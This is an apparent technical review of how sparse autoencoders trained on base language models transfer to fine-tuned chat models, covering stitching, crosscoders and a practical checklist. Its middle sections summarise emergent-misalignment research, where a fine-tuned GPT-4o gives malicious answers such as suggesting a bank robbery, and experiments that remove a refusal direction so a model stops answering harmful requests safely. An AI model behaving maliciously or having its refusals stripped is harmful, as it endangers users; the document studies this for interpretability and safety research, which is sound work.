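When a base model's SAE doesn't fit well enough, the simplest repair is to continue training it on the fine-tuned model's activations. The base-to-chat team did this for Mistral with 5 million tokens from the Pile, compared with 800 million for an SAE trained from scratch. They used smaller batches, so the extra training took about a tenth as many updates as full training despite using 1/160 of the tokens. For Qwen they used 2.5 million activations. The table includes the long activations that the earlier tables left out.

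| Chat model | SAE | L0 | Increase in loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Base, unchanged | 170 | 0.14 | 32.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Base, trained further | 86 | 0.11 | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Chat, from scratch | 101 | 0.08 | 69.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base, unchanged | 46 | 0.70 | −160.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base, trained further | 28 | 0.39 | 74.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat, from scratch | 28 | 0.43 | 76.2% |

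A small amount of further training recovered most of the lost reconstruction quality. The Mistral result was a first attempt, with no tuning of the settings. The team did not try this on Gemma, the one model that needed more than a fix for long activations. They also didn't check whether the adapted latents were as easy to interpret as those of an SAE trained from scratch.

A different approach leaves the SAE alone and translates the activations. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained a pair of maps between the residual streams of a smaller and a larger model. Each map multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds an offset, so it can stretch and shift activations as well as rotate them. Let *D***x** + **c** translate the new model's activations into the old model's coordinates, and let *U***y** + **e** translate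 back. Because both maps are linear apart from their offsets, they can be folded into the SAE's own weights:

$$W'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}D, \qquad \mathbf{b}'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$$

$$W'_{\text{dec}} = U\,W_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathbf{b}'_{\text{dec}} = U\,\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{e}$$

The result is an ordinary SAE for the new model, and each latent keeps its index. For activations with 4,096 entries, each map has about 17 million parameters, compared with about a billion for an SAE with 131k latents.

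Between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the translated SAEs left 21–42% of the variance unexplained, partly because activations in the smaller model have fewer entries, so the translated decoder can't reach every direction in the larger one. Two checkpoints of the same model wouldn't have that problem. The translated SAE was more useful as a starting point for training. When Chen and colleagues trained an SAE for Pythia 160M starting from one translated from Pythia 70M, they needed 30–50% less compute to reach about 90% explained variance than when they started from random weights. That figure includes the compute used to train the maps but assumes that the activations are already stored. For narrow SAEs, training the maps can take more compute than it saves.

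Researchers can also train one SAE for several models from the start. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one set of latents for four base models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent, such as number 500, is meant to stand for the same concept in all of them. During training, the activations of all four models jointly determine which latents are active half the time, and those of one randomly selected model do so the other half, so that the SAE also works when only one model is running. On average, the shared SAE explained 80.3% of the variance, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs.

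To add another model, Ognev and colleagues freeze the shared dictionary and train a new encoder and decoder to use the latents that the original models select. They report that this reconstructs activations about as well as a dedicated SAE, including for post-trained models. An encoder and decoder make up nearly all of an SAE's parameters, so this method doesn't avoid training the way a rotation does. Its main advantage is that researchers can keep the existing labels instead of describing thousands of latents again for each new checkpoint.

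## Whether latents keep their meaning after fine-tuning

Researchers can reuse an SAE's labels on a fine-tuned model only if each latent still responds to what it responded to before. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee this, as the 90-degree rotation example showed.

### What reconstruction scores leave open

Suppose a latent fires on warnings in web text, and fine-tuning makes a chat model produce the same direction whenever a user asks for something dangerous. The SAE would reconstruct the new activations well because it already has that direction, but someone relying on the old label would wrongly conclude that the user's message contains a warning.

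An SAE can also miss a concept added by fine-tuning without its explained variance falling much. If the SAE explains 80% of the variance, and a new concept that no latent can express makes up 1% of the fine-tuned model's variance, the explained variance falls only to about 79%. The concept is left in the reconstruction error, so someone reading only the latents won't see it.

When a latent stops firing after fine-tuning, the SAE alone can't show whether the model has lost the concept or now represents it in a different direction. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 2 along a latent's encoder direction, and the latent's threshold is 1. If fine-tuning rotates that vector by 70 degrees, its dot product with the encoder direction falls to 2 cos 70°, or about 0.68. If fine-tuning removes the concept, the dot product is 0. Both values are below the threshold, so the latent stays off.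 Researchers can distinguish the two cases by training a linear probe for the concept on the fine-tuned model.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports this problem with the Python version of Gemma 2B. The SAE failed to reconstruct that model's activations, yet about 10% of the ordinary latents sampled had activations that correlated above 0.8 between the base and fine-tuned models. The latents' direct effects on the output also looked very similar, scoring 0.95 on average. The researchers later added a correction because they had computed both effects from the same decoder direction, so the score mainly showed that the model's output matrix had barely changed. A latent can fire on the same tokens as before even if the fine-tuned model writes the concept in a somewhat different direction, and the reconstruction was too poor to tell which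 latents this applied to.

### Nearly parallel activations with different latents

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports a large gap between how much fine-tuning changes a model's activations and how much it changes the latent activations. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. The first three used 2,000 training examples each and the last used 50. Chopra compared the original and fine-tuned models on the same test passages, measuring the cosine similarity at each token between their activations and between their full lists of latent activations.

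The table gives the similarities at the end of training, for SAEs with 262k latents.

| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra reports the same pattern at widths of 16k and 65k and concludes that stable activations hide a substantial change in what the model represents. Much of the gap could have more mundane explanations.

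To begin with, a cosine similarity of 0.96 is not that close to 1. For two vectors of equal length,

$$\frac{\lVert \mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}' \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert} = \sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)} = \sqrt{0.08} \approx 0.28$$

so the difference between the vectors is 28% as long as either one. At 0.996, it is still 9%.

Firing thresholds can then magnify a modest difference. Suppose ten latents with perpendicular decoder directions are active at strength 1. Fine-tuning pushes four of them just below their thresholds and four others just above, also to strength 1. Each new latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with that of the latent it replaces and is perpendicular to the rest. The latent activations before and after fine-tuning share six of their ten active latents, so their cosine similarity is 0.6. But the reconstructed activations have a similarity of (6 + 4 × 0.9)/10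 = 0.96. These figures are close to the MultiNLI result at layer 22, even though fine-tuning in this example only replaced four latents with near-duplicates.

A shared mean could also contribute. Activations often have a large component that is the same on every token, and the SAE can remove much of it by subtracting an offset before encoding. If an unchanged mean makes up 90% of each activation's squared length, an overall similarity of 0.96 requires a similarity of only 0.6 between the remaining parts, since 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. The raw activations would then look stable mostly because of the mean, which carries no information about the token.

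Chopra doesn't report similarities with the mean removed, or how many of the changed latents were close to their thresholds. A useful control would be to add random noise as large as the change from fine-tuning to the original activations, and measure how much the latents change. The size of the activation change may not fully explain the change in latents. At layer 22, tool calling moved the activations slightly more than WildJailbreak did, but changed the latents much less. However, the two tasks used different test passages, and tool calling had only 13.

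The study also provides little evidence about transfer from base to chat models. Chopra's "base model" is the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, and the SAEs come from the Gemma Scope 2 release for that version. The SAEs therefore fit the starting checkpoint, which is a strength of the design, but the results describe what happens when someone fine-tunes a chat model a little further on one narrow task.

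Chopra also argues that safety training is unusual because it mostly affects early layers. For WildJailbreak, Chopra counted 30 affected latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, whereas no other task had more at layer 7 than at layer 22. The method lists ten latents for each direction of change it flags as unusual, so these counts represent three flagged directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarities in the table suggest the opposite, because WildJailbreak, like every other task, changed the latents more at layer 22 than at layer 7.

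### Existing concepts used in new places

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, accept that latents fire differently after fine-tuning, but argue that fine-tuning changes when the model uses its existing concepts more than it creates new ones. They trained TopK SAEs on the base versions of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. These SAEs reconstructed the chat versions' activations on chat text only about 7–9% worse than the comparison cases did.

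Similar activations could explain that success, so the researchers looked at tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. Between 13% and 17% of tokens in web text met this condition, depending on the layer. On these tokens, they compared the SAE's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two models' activations:

$$\text{explained ratio} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{chat}} \rVert^2}{\lVert \mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}$$

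The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base model's activation was. A ratio below 1 is easy to reach on these tokens. If the two models' activations have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and equal lengths, the denominator, which is the squared distance between them, is 20% of the activation's squared length, so an SAE error of 10% gives a ratio of 0.5.

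The two models' sets of active latents had a Jaccard overlap of 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active latents per token, the models shared about 18 to 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues reason that since reconstruction is still good, the low overlap must mean the chat model uses different existing concepts. But near-duplicate latents replacing each other would also give low overlap and good reconstruction. In a TopK SAE, a tiny change can also make any latent ranked close to 100th drop out of the active set.

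Their refusal experiment is stronger evidence. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and, for each version, picked the latents whose activation rose most on harmful instructions. They then combined the decoder directions of the top latents to match the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible. With 64 latents, the chat model's set reached a cosine similarity of 0.51 and the base model's set reached 0.34, while 64 random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions would usually reach less than 0.2. Only 5 of the 64 latents appeared in both sets.

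Galichin and colleagues also tested whether these combined directions affect refusal.

| 64 latents chosen from | Safe responses to harmful requests after removing the direction | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model | about 70% | under 5% |

Before the intervention, all responses to harmful requests were safe. Removing the direction built from the chat model's latents worked about as well as removing the true refusal direction. An SAE that had never been trained on the chat model therefore contained latents that together control refusal, one of the chat model's most distinctive behaviours.

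The experiment doesn't rule out that fine-tuning added new concepts, because a similarity of 0.51 accounts for only 26% of the refusal direction's squared length, and fine-tuning could have added some of the rest. The two checkpoints also received the instructions in different formats, the chat model in its chat format and the base model as plain text. Running the chat model on the plain text would show how much of the difference between checkpoints comes from the format.

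Even if the researchers are right, their result is a reason to be careful when reusing labels from before fine-tuning. If a latent that was mostly inactive on harmful instructions now fires on them, its old top examples no longer describe when it fires. The direction may still represent the old concept, which the chat model now applies to harmful requests. Researchers would have to read examples from both models to find out.

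### Tracing what fine-tuning changed

Several studies have used the same SAE on a model before and after fine-tuning, and their results suggest that the latents kept their meaning. The best known, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), from OpenAI, studies how a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In one example, a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

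The OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on text from GPT-4o's pre-training data. They applied it to post-trained GPT-4o before and after further fine-tuning on bad advice, using 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers. They ranked latents by how much their average activation rose after this fine-tuning, took the top 1,000, and steered the model with each one. Ten of these had the strongest effect on misalignment.

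The strongest of these, which the researchers call the toxic persona latent, fires on quotations from morally dubious characters in pre-training text and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Steering the original GPT-4o with this latent produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction made them less misaligned. The latent's activation rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one.

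The latent's activation also rose clearly when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, even though the models still scored 0% for misalignment on the usual evaluation. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples in the health-advice data and 75% in the code data.

This is good evidence that the latent kept its role, because the interventions worked on both checkpoints and their effects matched what the latent responds to in ordinary text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were favourable. The fine-tuning was brief, so they expected the model's representations to stay similar, and they suggest that longer training may need other tools. They also knew which behaviour they were looking for. Because they ranked only the latents of an existing SAE, their method could explain the change only in terms of existing directions.

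*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) finds a similar pattern in four models. Only 7–27% of latents changed activation at all after fine-tuning, and a small fraction accounted for most of the change. In every model, the amplified latents included ones for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play. These categories were clearest in the middle layers, while latents for prompt structure dominated the early layers and latents for output structure dominated the later ones. The percentages may be low partly because a latent that never fires on the test prompts also counts as unchanged.

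In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems and applied the same SAE before and after. One hundred latents accounted for 25% of the total change in activation. Zeroing the most-changed latents quickly reduced the model's accuracy on mathematics, while zeroing random latents had little effect. Random latents are a weak control, however, because most of them are off during a mathematics problem anyway. A fairer control would be latents that fire equally often on mathematics but barely changed during fine-tuning.

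The researchers assume that each latent keeps its meaning after fine-tuning, citing a remark in the Gemma Scope paper. Another of their results offers some support for this assumption. They put worked solutions in the original model's prompt, without fine-tuning it, and recorded which latents changed. Of the 100 that changed most, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most after fine-tuning. An overlap this large would be very unlikely if fine-tuning had scrambled the latents' meanings.

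### Training one dictionary on both checkpoints

An SAE trained on one checkpoint has no way to give a new concept its own latent. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, avoids this by learning a single dictionary from both checkpoints. At each token, it reads the base and chat activations and computes one set of latent activations *fⱼ*. Each latent has two decoder directions, one for each model:

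$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}}$$

If only the chat model has a concept, the base direction of its latent serves no purpose and should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore identified "chat-only" latents by comparing the lengths of each latent's base and chat directions. This seemed to be a direct way to list the concepts that fine-tuning had created.

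Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these latents were not specific to the chat model at all. The cause was the sparsity penalty, which for each latent was

$$\lambda f_j\left(\lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert\right)$$

This penalty can make a shared concept look new in two ways. One is complete shrinkage, an extreme form of the shrinkage that affects ordinary L1 SAEs. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model. If the crosscoder reconstructs a length of *a* for the base model, that part of the loss is (0.15 − *a*)² + λ*a*. For any λ of 0.3 or more, this loss is lowest at *a* = 0, so the latent has no base direction even though the base model has the concept.

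The other is latent decoupling. If both models represent a concept with a vector of length 1, the crosscoder can use one shared latent, with a penalty of λ(1 + 1), or a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that always fire together, with a penalty of λ + λ. The penalties are equal, so training does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

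To detect these false positives, they developed latent scaling. They take the contribution that a supposedly chat-only latent makes to the chat model and find the multiple β of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_t \lVert \beta f_j(t)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{x}_t^{\text{base}} \rVert^2$$

They compute the same number for the chat model and divide the base model's number by it. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is about as strong in the base model. Repeating the calculation separately on the reconstruction and the reconstruction error distinguishes shrinkage from decoupling. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction error, while in decoupling other latents have supplied it to the base model's reconstruction.

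Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Judging by the length of their decoder directions, 3,176 latents looked chat-only, but most of them failed the latent scaling test. A BatchTopK crosscoder with the same L0 had fewer chat-only latents, but most of those passed. BatchTopK doesn't penalize the length of decoder directions, and its limit on the number of active latents discourages using two latents where one would do.

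They then checked which latents matter for the chat model's behaviour. They added a set of latents' chat contributions to the base model's activation, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. For BatchTopK, they took the 3,176 latents that looked most chat-specific by length and split them in half. On nine tokens near the start of each response, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the half that looked more chat-specific did no better than the other half. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as the BatchTopK latents. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned useful chat latents, but ranking them by length didn't identify them.

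Many of the BatchTopK latents are easy to interpret. One fires strongly when a user asks the model "When were you scared?" and only weakly on "When are people scared?" Another fires when the user states something false, and several respond to different reasons for refusing. About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on chat-format tokens.

In the same experiment, using all the latents closed 59% of the gap when measured over full responses. Combining the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more. So even a crosscoder trained on both models leaves much of the chat model's behaviour outside its latents, at least after the first few tokens.

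Crosscoders don't resolve whether features drift during fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires in different contexts. If the base model uses a direction only in crime fiction and the chat model also uses it at the end of harmful requests, the crosscoder may learn a separate latent for the requests and classify it as chat-only. Researchers could check this by searching the base model's activations for other text where the same direction appears. The main results come from the middle layers of small models, although the artefacts also appeared in Llama 3 chat models and in models trained with reinforcement learning.

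### Better reconstruction with worse detection

Training an SAE on the fine-tuned model itself avoids the problem of borrowed labels, but it doesn't always give the most useful latents. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) wanted a classifier that recognised AI-written text and whose decisions could be explained. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B as a detector and trained SAEs on it, starting from Gemma Scope. They compared these with Gemma Scope SAEs applied to the base model, both as released and after further training on the same texts. In each case, a simple classifier used the latents to decide whether a text was AI-written.

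The table shows results on COLING, a collection of human and AI-written texts. F1 scores are percentages.

| Model | SAE | L0, layer 22 | Variance unexplained, layer 22 | F1, familiar kinds of text | F1, new kinds of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Gemma Scope, unchanged | – | – | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| Base | Trained further | 74 | 13.8% | 92.6 | 92.2 |
| Fine-tuned detector | Trained further | 7 | 5.2% | 97.5 | 76.1 |
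| Fine-tuned detector | None | – | – | 98.0 | 75.2 |

The SAE for the fine-tuned detector had less than half the reconstruction error with about a tenth as many active latents. Its classifier did best on familiar text, but on new text it did much worse than either classifier built on the base model.

The problem may come from the detector rather than the SAE. The detector's own score fell from 98.0 to 75.2 on new text, and the SAE reproduced this weakness as well as the detector's strength. Fine-tuning for a yes-or-no decision may also leave less information for an SAE to reconstruct. The L0 of the detector's SAEs fell from 40 at layer 7 to 7 at layer 22, while the L0 for the base model didn't fall with depth. A low reconstruction error could therefore mean that the activations had become simpler, not that the latents had improved.

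Nobody applied the base model's SAE to the fine-tuned detector, so the model and the SAE changed together in this comparison, and the results are not evidence that borrowed SAEs work better. They suggest that someone who wants to classify text, and has no particular interest in the fine-tuned model, may be better off using the base model with its own SAE. The latents' labels are still worth reading in that case, because Dugan and colleagues found that some of the unchanged SAE's most influential latents responded to HTML and software licences.

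### Checks for a borrowed SAE

Someone who wants to use an existing SAE on a fine-tuned model can test most of these problems with activations from the two checkpoints and a modest set of labelled examples:

1. Find out exactly which checkpoint, layer and kind of text the SAE was trained on. "Base" may mean a pre-trained model or just whatever model the researchers started from.
2. Run the same text through both checkpoints and compare explained variance, L0 and the increase in loss. Repeat this on the kind of text the fine-tuned model will process, and report tokens with very long activations separately. If reconstruction fails, don't interpret any latent until the SAE has been adapted.
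3. For each latent that matters to the analysis, correlate its activations on the two checkpoints. An average over all latents can hide the few that changed.
4. Collect new examples from the fine-tuned model, including weak and medium activations, and write the label again without looking at the old one. Then measure precision and recall on labelled text.
5. Add random noise to the original activations, as large as the change from fine-tuning, and count how many latents switch on or off. Only changes well beyond that level need an explanation in terms of concepts.
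6. If a latent has gone silent, train a linear probe for its concept on the fine-tuned model. If the probe succeeds, compare its direction with the latent's decoder direction and with a probe from the original model.
7. Train another probe on the reconstruction error. If it can detect the behaviour under study, the latents are leaving out relevant information, and a crosscoder or an SAE trained on the fine-tuned model may be needed.
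8. Steer with the latent, or remove it, in the fine-tuned model itself. Compare the effect with that of other latents that are about equally active on the same text.
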